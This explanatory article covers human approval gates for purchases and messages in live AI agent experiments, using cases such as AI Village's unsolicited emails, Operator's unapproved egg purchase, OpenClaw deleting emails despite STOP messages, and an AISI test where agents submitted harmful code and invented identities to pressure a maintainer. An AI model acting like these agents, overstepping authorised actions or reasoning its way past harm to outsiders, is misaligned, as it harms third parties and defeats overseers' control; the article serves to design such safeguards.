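# Human approval of purchases and messages in live AI agent experiments

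## What human sign-off is in a live agent experiment

Human sign-off is the requirement that a person approve an AI agent's action before it takes effect. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses those steps itself. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can also use tools, which are software functions that search the web, send an email or pay for something. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treat being agentic as a matter of degree. By their account, a system is more agentic if it can achieve harder goals, work in more complex settings, cope better with surprises and operate with less supervision.

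A live agent experiment is a study in which an AI agent acts on real services, money or people. In a simulation, the customers and money are imaginary, so the agent's mistakes affect nobody. One well-known live experiment is the shop that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened in its San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. A Claude model chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over the workplace chat service Slack, while staff of Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked it.

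Suppose an agent runs a shop like that one, with a working email account and a way to buy stock. Much of its work, such as reading suppliers' web pages, keeping notes and working out margins, affects no one else. An outbound action is anything the agent does that takes effect outside the experiment, such as making a purchase, sending a message, publishing a post, making a booking or submitting code. Ordering chocolate milk is an outbound action, and so is emailing a dairy for a quote. A third party is a person or organisation that the experiment affects but that never agreed to take part, such as the clerk who spends a morning preparing that quote.

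Whether an action is outbound depends on how the researchers set up the tools, regardless of what they tell the agent. In the first phase of Anthropic's shop, the customers and their payments were real, but the email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The agent's messages to suppliers therefore reached only the people running the study. If the tool had been connected to a real mail server, the same messages would have reached people outside the study.

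### One purchase, step by step

An approval gate holds an agent's outbound action until a person approves, edits or rejects it. The process has five steps: the agent proposes an action, the system holds it, a person sees the request, the person decides, and the system carries out the decision and records it.

Say a customer asks the shop for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk. The agent finds a seller and proposes to buy 48 cartons for $96. To do this, the language model writes a text request that names the purchasing tool and gives the seller, product, quantity, price and delivery address. The model can only write the request, so nothing is bought until other software acts on it.

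At a gate, the software that would normally pass the order to the seller puts it in a queue instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a general handbook from 2026, describes what happens when nobody is at hand. The agent pauses, notifies a person by email or Slack, and resumes after approval. Under the handbook's rule for when to stop, the agent must ask if its estimated chance of success falls below a set threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds the amount it may spend alone. Software can read the price and the type of action directly from the request. The estimate of success is less reliable, because somebody or something has to produce it, and the threshold won't stop an agent that is confidently wrong.

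Next the approver, the person who decides at the gate, sees the request. A key challenge, according to Shavit and colleagues, is giving this person enough context to understand what they are approving. A line reading "48 Chocomel, $96" looks harmless because it omits that one customer asked for one carton and that the storeroom holds about 30 of any product, roughly the capacity in Anthropic's shop.

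An approver who knows about the storeroom might reduce the order to 24 cartons. They could also approve it unchanged or reject it. The agent receives the decision as text and reads it before its next step. A short reason helps, because an agent told only "no" may well propose the same order again.

Finally, the system places the order for 24 cartons and writes an entry in the proposal log, which records every action the agent proposed, what the approver decided and what was done. The entry should include all three because the shop's accounts would show only a sensible purchase of 24 cartons at $48, and not that the agent had asked for 48 cartons, more than the storeroom could hold.

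### Instructions, live watching and later review

An approval gate takes up somebody's time at every action it covers, and there are less time-consuming ways to keep an agent in check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work, about how they oversee agents that write code. The developers set limits and gave instructions beforehand, worked out plans with the agent, watched it run (though seldom), and reviewed the results.

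Instructions can prevent some of the mistakes an agent would make through haste. The December instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that one of the most effective changes in the second phase of its shop was a prompt that made the agent check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them to a customer. But an instruction cannot block an action the agent takes anyway. One of the developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent will sometimes "go on a tangent and do its own stuff", and Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that shop agents commonly gave discounts that their instructions forbade. "Ask me before you buy anything" is an instruction too, so unless the software also holds the order, the agent can still buy without asking.

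Agreeing on a plan with the agent is closer to approval, but it is not the same as approving the specific action. An approver who says yes to "restock the chocolate milk" has not seen that the order is for 48 cartons. Several of the developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did.

Live watching means following the agent's screen or activity log as it works, ready to stop it. A watcher can stop a long action partway through. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and is shut down after sending two invitations. The shutdown prevents the other three invitations, but two people now have an invitation to a meeting that may never take place. A watcher has little time to stop a single order that goes through in a second.

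Few people keep watching an agent while it works. Most of the developers in the Microsoft interviews never looked at the agent's reasoning while it ran, and the rest skimmed it. The researchers suspect this was because the developers handed out small, quick tasks, so the finding does not show that watching fails where people try it. A shop that trades for weeks is harder to watch, though. On sensitive websites such as email services, OpenAI uses a "watch mode" that pauses the agent when the user goes idle or leaves the page. This can establish that somebody is there, but not that they are reading.

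Scheduled checks relieve people of constant watching. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, once with a check only at the end of the task and once with extra checks along the way, which a mathematical model timed to keep the expected total time low. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the extra checks, and tasks took 13.54 per cent less time with them. This is decent evidence for checking early, but the model was designed to minimise the user's time, including time spent redoing steps after an error, and an email to a supplier can't be redone once it is sent. Scheduled checks protect third parties only if one happens to fall just before the message goes out. An approval gate is meant to ensure a check at that point.

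Later review means reading the record of an agent's actions after the fact. Shavit and colleagues recommend a ledger of these actions as a lighter method than approval, for actions that are easier to reverse. It lets a person survey far more activity without slowing the agent down. In the shop, a person who reads the log each evening can correct a bad price, cancel an order that has not shipped, and change the instructions so that the mistake does not recur, but cannot recall a message that someone has already received. The white paper describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. A ledger would have recorded that purchase but not prevented it. At Andon Labs, an agent running a vending machine wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute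 of Technology (MIT) to ask about licensing its language-processing algorithms. A human reviewer stopped the email, which MIT would have received before anyone saw it in an evening review.

### Approvers and human proxies

An approver decides whether an action goes ahead, and software carries out the decision. A human proxy carries out the agent's request personally, so nothing happens unless that person acts. In the second phase of its shop, Anthropic let the agent browse and compare suppliers on the web but gave it no payment interface, to make sure it "always checked with a human before making purchases". The person who paid for the goods was therefore a proxy.

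If an approver is away and the gate is wrongly set to count silence as consent, the order goes through, whereas if a proxy is away, nobody places the order and the shop runs out of chocolate milk. A proxy may also choose a different pack size or a seller they trust more, which makes the record wrong unless they write down what they did. And a proxy can place an order as thoughtlessly as an approver can click "approve".

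The approver's interests also matter. In a consumer product, the approver is the customer, who wants the goods and pays for any mistake. In a live experiment, the approver is usually a member of the research team who wants the study to keep moving, while the recipient, such as a clerk at a dairy, bears the consequences of a bad email. The recipient has no say in whether the email is sent, so the approver has to review the request partly on the recipient's behalf.

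### Where the practice comes from

The idea of keeping a "human in the loop" predates language models. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm, and to the debate over autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts. The idea also has roots in machine learning, where people's corrections help train the model.

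In 2023, Shavit and colleagues applied the idea to AI agents. They argued that some decisions, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction, are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. But a person with many requests to approve has less time to think about each one. Shavit and colleagues asked how to keep such reviews from becoming a "rubber stamp" and suggested minimum review times as one possibility. They left that question open, along with the question of which interactions should always need approval. They also noted that an agent barred from doing something itself could use email, which it is allowed to send, to persuade somebody else to do it. If the shop requires approval only for purchases, its agent could get around that requirement in the same way.

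Approval reached consumers in January 2025 with Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on its customers' behalf. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives the example of buying shoes. The agent could find the shoes and go to the checkout by itself, but it was supposed to ask before completing the purchase. It was also supposed to ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and it was not allowed to trade stocks at all. The model itself decided when to ask, and in OpenAI's tests it did so in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have. OpenAI has since folded Operator into a broader product, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, lists confirmations for high-impact actions and the watch mode among the safeguards, with a warning that these do not remove all risk.

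Some live experiments let agents act without human sign-off. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Andon Labs now has agents running whole shops and cafés with no human "decision-makers". When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers, so it was dealing directly with people outside the laboratory.

### Two difficulties

One difficulty for teams that want sign-off is that people stop checking what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve prompt after prompt just to keep the agent going and pay less and less attention as they do. This decline is known as approval fatigue. An approver who rubber-stamps requests, approving them without examining them, still produces a proposal log with a human decision in every entry, so it is hard to tell from the log alone whether the approver was careful.

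The other difficulty is that a supervised agent may not show what an unsupervised one would do. Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular intervention by its staff, and Anthropic reported that its agents still needed a great deal of human support. The revenue of such a shop therefore reflects the work of both the agent and its helpers. The agent may also behave differently if it knows that a person checks every order. It might become more careful, or it might propose purchases it would never have made alone, assuming that somebody will catch the bad ones. Finally, an approval step can prevent researchers from seeing what an action would have led to. Because the email to MIT was never sent, Andon Labs did not see what a vending machine agent would have done with a reply.

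## Choosing which actions must wait for a person

A team has to sort the agent's possible actions beforehand into free, held and forbidden ones. The agent may take free actions alone. Held actions wait at the approval gate, and forbidden actions may not go ahead even with approval. Sorting is necessary because the shop's agent would sell very little if it had to wait for approval every time it opened a supplier's web page, but would send strangers unchecked emails if it never had to wait.

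The sorting starts with a list of every way the agent can affect the outside world. To make it, experimenters can go through what the agent has (accounts, passwords, payment methods, network access, people who will do things if it asks) and write down what each would let it change outside the experiment. This works better than listing the agent's tools, because one tool can allow very different actions. With a web browser, the shop's agent can read prices, fill in a contact form, open an account, post a review or buy a pallet of milk.

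The team then rates each action on four points. Severity is how much harm the action would do if it were a mistake. Reversibility is how easily somebody could undo it, which depends partly on whether anyone would notice in time. The other two points are whether the harm would fall on a third party and whether the action commits the experimenters to anything, such as a contract, a subscription or a promise to a customer.

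One bad rating should be enough to hold an action, because averaging the four ratings would hide that rating. An email asking a dairy for a quote looks safe on average because it does little harm and commits the team to nothing, but nobody can recall it and a stranger has to deal with it. It makes sense to forbid an action if a single wrong approval would do more damage than the team could bear, or if the experiment doesn't need the action. The team should also rate an action at the volume the agent can reach, because an agent that can send one thank-you note can send a hundred. No list of actions is complete, so any action not on the list should also wait for a person.

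### Operator's policy and the final step

In its policy for Operator, its browsing agent, OpenAI separated tasks, which are what the user wants, from actions, which are the steps the model takes to get there. For example, buying shoes is a task, while searching for them and paying are actions. OpenAI graded both by how severely they could harm the user or others and how easily a bad outcome could be reversed. Depending on the grade, the model was supposed to act alone, ask first or refuse. The tasks it was supposed to refuse included banking transactions and stock trades.

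Before adding these safeguards, OpenAI tried the model on 100 prompts resembling ordinary requests and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. How serious an error is doesn't always match how hard it is to reverse, so a team needs to rate both. A wrong dish is hard to take back but hardly matters. A wrong reminder takes seconds to correct, but only if the user notices it before missing a dose.

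Only one of the five errors, the misdirected email, clearly affected someone other than the user. In a live experiment, errors usually affect other people, so the team also has to rate the harm to third parties.

Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any request, specified when it should ask for approval. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the relevant part in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, using a copy that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had obtained. The model was to ask before the final step of any task with "external side effects", including purchases, messages, appointments, deletions and account changes. It was not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart.

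Asking for approval only at payment works well for shopping. Filling a cart costs nothing, and a user who has to approve every item has less patience left to check the payment. The approver also has more information at that point, because the order has a total price and a delivery address.

Requiring approval only before the final step of a task can be too late, because earlier steps may also have outside effects. If an agent sends five meeting invitations and a person reviews only the last, four guests have already been invited. A ticket site may reserve seats as soon as a buyer puts them in the cart, which stops anyone else from buying them for several minutes. A wholesaler may show its prices only to visitors who have opened an account and accepted its terms. In a live experiment, it is safer to require approval for every step that has an effect outside the experiment, wherever it falls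 in the task, and to let the agent do preparatory work without approval.

### The AI Village emails of December 2025

AI Village is a live agent experiment that the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025. Agents built on models from several companies share a group chat, and each has its own computer, internet access and a Google account with email. On 22 December 2025 Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, gave its ten agents the goal "do random acts of kindness" for the week. He asked for as many acts as they could manage, for a variety of people. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

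The agents divided up the work within minutes, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an entry in the project's timeline that a Claude model wrote and that may contain errors. One agent would thank people in AI, another would thank the maintainers of open-source software, and a third would fix bugs. On the first day one agent sent 24 thank-you emails and another sent 11. By Christmas Day the count of completed acts had reached 157. The agents carefully checked that each email had gone out, looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then in the Sent folder. But Binksmith had asked them to confirm that recipients were pleased, and the timeline mentions one warm reply, from a chair-caning business, while many emails got no reply.

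One of the Christmas emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language and of UTF-8, the standard text encoding on the web. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the episode from the project's logs. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found an address for Pike in the records of a public code repository. Over the next six minutes it entered the address, a subject line and six paragraphs of thanks, and clicked Send. The steps before that click were equivalent to filling a shopping cart without placing the order. Requiring approval for the click alone would have kept the email from Pike, and a person would have had only one decision to make.

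Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky with a furious answer attacking both the thanks and the money and resources that go into such machines. Dan Abramov, a well-known web developer, wrote back that spamming people was not a kindness and asked the agents to confirm that they had discussed it. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, replied with one word, "Stop."

On 26 December the team changed the agents' prompt to rule out unsolicited email, and Binksmith told them directly not to write to anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents gave up the emails and started preparing contributions to other people's open-source projects. Thirty-seven minutes after his first message, Binksmith had to rule out code submissions and comments on the code-sharing site GitHub as well. The first ban covered only email, but people had been bothered by having to deal with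 something they had not asked for. Unrequested code submissions cause the same problem because a maintainer has to read them.

### Willison's objection and Binksmith's reply

An earlier AI Village post, *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, described some 300 emails that the project's agents had tried to send to charities and game journalists. Most contained false claims. Willison thought the post missed the point. He argued that agents will obviously make mistakes and that the fault lay in letting them send unsolicited email to real people without human review. He added that the decision to take up a stranger's time should remain with a human.

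Binksmith answered that the study is meant to find out how well agents do real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an event, and that this requires them to interact with the real world. In a line that Hawking quotes in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, he also called it valuable to observe how agents approach open-ended goals. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that the team should probably have changed the prompt sooner, when the agents were emailing organisations about poverty, and that people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted.

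If 157 people each spent a minute on an email, they spent less than three hours in total, which supports Binksmith's point about time. But this counts only the reading time for one project in one week, and it leaves out the annoyance, which was most of the harm in Pike's case. Other experiments email the same people. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) published an email he had received from an agent that said it had a server, a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to bring the wallet to $10. The agent listed three rules it was working under, on its operator's identity, forged documents and claiming to be human, none of which would have kept it from writing to strangers. Well-known people will hear from every experiment that lets agents make first contact without approval, though each team can truthfully describe its own share as small.

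Binksmith's point about access is sound, but it doesn't justify what happened. A merchandise store needs some contact with suppliers and customers, and a team can allow that without letting agents send unsolicited messages to anyone they choose. In the kindness week, most of the observable behaviour came before any message was sent, including how the agents chose recipients, divided the work and worded the messages. If messages had needed approval, the study would mainly have lost some of the few replies it received.

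Willison's rule has a gap too. The email to Pike was polite, described his work correctly, and carried a notice that the sender was an AI system, so a reviewer on the team who didn't expect people to mind might well have approved it. Human review would have stopped the email only if the reviewer had asked whether Pike was likely to want it. The team could have guessed that he wouldn't. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the project's review of its first year, Tekofsky grants that incidents like this one could have been foreseen, but maintains that their severity is hard to predict.

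A rule against contacting strangers also has a drawback. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that such rules made outreach harder when the agents later raised money for Doctors Without Borders. By her account, the agents added to the difficulty by putting more effort into proving that their campaign was trustworthy than into reaching donors by the means they still had.

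### The rule AI Village follows now

The project has since moved close to Willison's position. In *How the AI Village works*, a guide published after the project's first year, Binksmith explains that agents must now request approval before they contact real people or post on websites meant for people. The agent states the recipient and the content, and staff approve the message only if it should provide "substantial value" to the recipient. The team added this requirement because agents often overestimated the value of their messages to people or didn't consider it at all.

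Asking whether a message is valuable to its recipient gives reviewers a standard for deciding, which review alone lacked. This test would almost certainly have stopped the thank-you notes, but it would allow, for example, a report of a serious bug to the person who can fix it. The arrangement still relies on agents to use the approval tool. As Willison pointed out, an agent with unrestricted use of a computer could register for a free email account elsewhere.

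Agents need no approval to reply to people who wrote to them first, or to contact AI systems outside the project. The exemption for replies is reasonable, since those people chose to write. The exemption for AI systems is harder to apply. In March 2026 the project set its agents the goal of interacting with outside agents. According to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!*, they opened more than 20 outreach "issues", which are posts on a software project's public page, in the first half hour. If a person maintains that page, the post reaches that person even if the agent meant it for an AI.

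Some professional users of AI agents also choose to approve messages to other people themselves, although nobody had complained to them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes companies that let an automatic reviewer, a separate AI model, approve or block their coding agents' actions. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set the reviewer not to approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses the reviewer for all his own coding but checks the agent's reviews of other people's code himself. These users dislike clicking "approve", and messages to others are among the few things they still approve themselves. The post is weak evidence of how common this habit is, because it appeared on the product vendor's website and features three satisfied customers.

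### Going by effect: the AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran into a problem that no rule about email would have solved. It was measuring how well seven models, acting as agents, could attack simulated computer networks to find a protected piece of data. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and left internet access on so the agents could download the tools they needed.

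The agents also used the connection to reach people. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

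In the most serious case, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and opened accounts under invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files through an online file-transfer service, and one agent left public notes offering to work with other agents. AISI found no harm from this conduct, though it judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The conduct began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic.

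A team that sorted actions by tool would probably have classed a code submission as programming, a new account as administration and a file transfer as storage, and required approval for none of them. Yet each reached a person who had never agreed to take part. The networks in these tests were simulated, but the study became a live agent experiment without anyone deciding that it should. A more useful test is whether an action will leave someone outside the experiment with something to read, decide, clean up or pay for. Under that test, "internet access for downloads" covers several entries, because the same connection also carries uploads, posts and sign-ups.

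The team also cannot rely on the agent to sort the actions, because an agent may classify an action correctly and still take it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

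AISI's tests were unusual because they required hacking skills and because, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to act as if it could not succeed within the rules. A shop agent trying to get chocolate milk is much less likely to invent identities. But it can reach people through the same channels, and even a well-meant code submission takes up a maintainer's time. AISI now requires a reason to give an agent internet access, which used to be the default. In a follow-up post, AISI (2026) argued that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

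### The shop's actions, sorted

Suppose the shop's agent has a browser, an email account and a payment card. Its customers are staff who have agreed to take part, and it usually buys Chocomel from one seller at $2 a carton. The team might sort the agent's actions as follows.

| Action | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier's public price page | Free | It changes nothing outside, and nobody has to respond. |
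| Put 24 cartons in an online shopping cart | Free | The agent can empty the cart, and no money has moved. Where a site reserves the goods, the team should hold this too. |
| Reorder 24 cartons for $48 from the usual seller | Free, within a weekly limit | The team knows the seller, the price and the refund terms. The likely worst result is too much chocolate milk. |
| Answer a factual question from a dairy that wrote to the shop | Free, if the reply promises nothing | The dairy expects an answer. |
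| Send a first email to a dairy to ask for a quote | Held | Nobody can recall it, and it takes up a stranger's time. |
| Place a first order with a new supplier, at any price | Held | It gives card details to an unknown firm and accepts terms that nobody on the team has read. |
| Open an account with a wholesaler | Held | It accepts terms in the team's name and leaves the team's details behind. |
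| Publish a post or a product review | Held | Outsiders read it, and copies survive deletion. |
| Sign a 12-month supply contract | Forbidden | It would bind the team after the study ends. If the shop needs one, a person can negotiate it. |
| Submit code or upload files to an outside project | Forbidden | Somebody has to examine them, and a shop has no need to send them. |
| Write again to someone who asked the shop to stop | Forbidden | The recipient has already decided. |

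The two purchases show why price alone is a poor guide to which orders need approval. A $10 order from an unknown website can lead to a misused card, a subscription hidden in the small print or a refund that never comes, while the $48 reorder puts only about $48 at risk. If the first order from the new supplier goes well, the team can add it to the list of usual sellers so that later orders don't have to wait for approval.

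Reorders that don't need approval still need limits that software can check. With a cap of $50 an order and no weekly cap, the agent could spend $960 in 20 orders of $48 without asking for approval. The limits should also account for stock, because 24 more cartons won't fit in a storeroom that can hold about 30 and already has 20.

With email, the recipient matters more than the wording. However well the agent writes, its first message to the dairy goes to a clerk who has never heard of the shop. If the clerk writes back to ask how many cartons the shop sells in a week, an answer is welcome, and a two-day wait for approval might be a nuisance to the clerk. But "40 a week, please start on Monday" also answers the question, and it commits the shop to spending about $80 a week. Software can check whether the shop has received email from an address before, but it has to understand a reply to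 judge whether it contains a promise. Until the team has a reliable way to do that, it should hold replies as well. Exempting everyone who has written in would also have left the agents free to answer van Rossum's "Stop", which is why the table has a separate entry for people who want no more messages.

These marks can go out of date. AISI wrote that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. At AI Village, the agents already had email accounts the week before Christmas, when their goal was to play each other at chess. The new goal led the agents to send mass email from those accounts within a day, so a team should review its list whenever the goal changes, even if the agent's tools stay the same.

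## Making sure the agent cannot act before approval

Marking an action as held has no effect unless something makes the agent wait, which a team can arrange in three ways. The model can be trained or instructed to ask for approval. Software can hold the action, so that an order for chocolate milk goes into a queue whether or not the model asked. Or a person can keep the only payment card or the only send button, as in the second phase of Anthropic's shop.

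The three methods differ in how much has to go wrong before an unapproved order reaches a seller. If the agent is only instructed to ask first, one lapse by the model is enough. If software blocks unapproved orders, the agent has to find a route the software doesn't cover, or the software has to have a fault. If a person holds the payment card and places the orders, that person has to buy the wrong thing. The work required increases in the same order. An instruction takes a minute to write, a software gate needs engineering work whenever the agent gets a new tool, and a person with the card has to spend time on every purchase.

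### How often agents ask by habit

OpenAI's main safeguard against mistakes like the 13 in its trial of 100 prompts was having Operator ask the user for approval. OpenAI tested this on 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action and reported an average confirmation recall of 92 per cent. This means Operator asked for approval in 92 per cent of the cases that needed it and failed to ask in about one in twelve.

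OpenAI also stated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by approximately 90 per cent. That figure depends on the user as well as the model. If the agent asks for confirmation 92 per cent of the time and errors are spread evenly across tasks, users would have to stop about 98 of every 100 errors they are shown to reduce the risk that much, which is a demanding assumption.

OpenAI has kept testing whether its later models ask for approval before acting. When it moved Operator to a newer model in May 2025, it reran the same test (OpenAI, 2025). The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) added separate scores for critical actions such as payments. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced a revised test, which the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports.

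| Model | Date | Overall or general | Payments | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | No separate score | No separate score |
| Operator, based on o3 | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | No separate score |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

Differences of a point or two in the table mean little. The ChatGPT agent card lists the two versions of Operator at 90.8 and 92.1 per cent, slightly below the scores OpenAI first published for them. OpenAI also considered ChatGPT agent's 91 per cent an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were scoring errors. The 2026 figures in the "general" column cover one category of the revised test, whereas the 2025 figures cover all the actions tested. Still, the table does not suggest that the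 general habit has improved much in 18 months.

The scores for payments and high-stakes messages are much higher. But a first email to a dairy would probably not count as high-stakes, so recall for most of the messages a shop's agent sends would likely be closer to the general score. Recall also penalises only missed requests, not unnecessary ones. An agent that asked before every click would score 100 per cent, but its approver would have too many requests to handle.

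Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has trained the model to follow a platform-wide confirmation policy for high-risk actions together with a policy that the developer writes into the instructions. Before that, it trained a single confirmation policy into the model. Experimenters can now add "submitting a contact form" to the list of actions that need confirmation without waiting for a new model. However, whether the model asks for confirmation now depends partly on the developer's policy being well written and staying in the model's context.

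OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how much a confirmation policy in a model's instructions reduces unauthorised actions. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications, including email, browsing and sales, and deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Adding the policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The rate of unauthorised messages to outsiders fell from 12.9 to 8.4 per cent for Sol and from 1.7 to 1.4 per cent for Astra.

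A few lines of text therefore prevented most of Sol's unauthorised transactions, so they are worth writing. But Sol also asked before 98 per cent of payments in the ordinary test. A high score for asking evidently doesn't carry over to situations in which it is unclear what the user has authorised. Live experiments produce many such situations, because suppliers and customers can write anything to the agent.

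### Watch mode

OpenAI added a watch mode to back up the agents' habit of asking for approval. Operator worked only in this mode on email services and other sites where a mistake could do more damage, where it paused whenever the user went idle or left the page. In ChatGPT agent, watch mode started when the agent used its visual browser on a sensitive site, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task.

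Watch mode stops the agent when nobody is there, as every approval gate should. But it doesn't require a user who is there to decide anything, so if the agent skips its request for confirmation, the email is sent without approval.

### The $31 eggs

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. According to his column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, the agent needed his passwords for grocery delivery services to search them, and he didn't think about the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order, so it switched to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his phone alerted him to a purchase.

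Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. A tip, a priority fee and charges for delivery, service and a bag brought the total to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Fowler had asked for a search and never told the agent to buy anything. OpenAI replied that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and making the requirements stricter. The perfect payment scores in the table all date from after this purchase.

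Watch mode didn't help, because the agent kept working after Fowler had left. Only the agent's habit of asking for approval kept it from using the saved card, and once it didn't ask. If he had removed the card from his Instacart account first, the agent would have stopped at a checkout page that required a card number.

### The OpenClaw inbox

A year later, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran into a different weakness with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage its user's email and calendar. She had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started removing emails anyway. She sent it four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer hosting it to stop it (posts reproduced in Willison,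 2026).

According to Yue, the agent had lost the instruction to wait. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, OpenClaw replaces older parts of the conversation with a short summary, which is called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the summary left out the instruction.

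This is the likely cause, but nobody has established it. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the exchange that followed. Yue asked whether the agent remembered the rule, and the agent said that it did and that it had broken the rule. That answer is only weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just repeated the rule. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that Yue had earlier deleted every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive. She thought she might have missed one, but said she hadn't worked that part out.

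On either explanation, the rule existed only as text, and the agent could delete emails from the start. The agent told Yue afterwards that it had saved a hard rule to its memory to show the plan, get approval, and then act. A rule in a memory file may survive compaction better than a line in a conversation, but the model still has to follow it.

Yue had tested the arrangement for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called the incident a "rookie mistake", but a careful experimenter could easily make it. A short trial won't show what happens when the context window is full, because it never fills the window. An agent that runs a shop for a month will fill it many times. The team also needs a way to stop the agent without going through its conversation, such as a phone-operated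 switch that cuts off its network access.

Yue lost her own email, but OpenClaw can also send unwanted messages to other people. The Daily Star also cites a Bloomberg report that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account and found it sending more than 500 unsolicited messages to his contacts.

### Closing the other routes

A software gate works even if the model was never given the approval rule or fails to follow it, provided that the agent can act only through the gate. The first step in building one is therefore to remove the agent's direct access to anything it could use to make purchases or send messages. The program that carries out approved requests should hold the card number, the mail password and the logged-in shopping account, on a machine the agent can't reach. The agent gets a tool that can only submit proposals for approval.

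This is harder in a browser, because a click on "Place order" looks much like a click on "Next page" to the software that passes on the agent's clicks. Making dangerous clicks ineffective is more reliable than trying to recognise them. If the agent's browser has no saved card and no account with credit, the agent can fill a cart on any site but can't pay. It then submits the cart as a proposal, and the approved payment happens elsewhere. Contact forms don't need a card, so the team also has to block form submissions or limit the agent to sites where the team has checked what a submission does.

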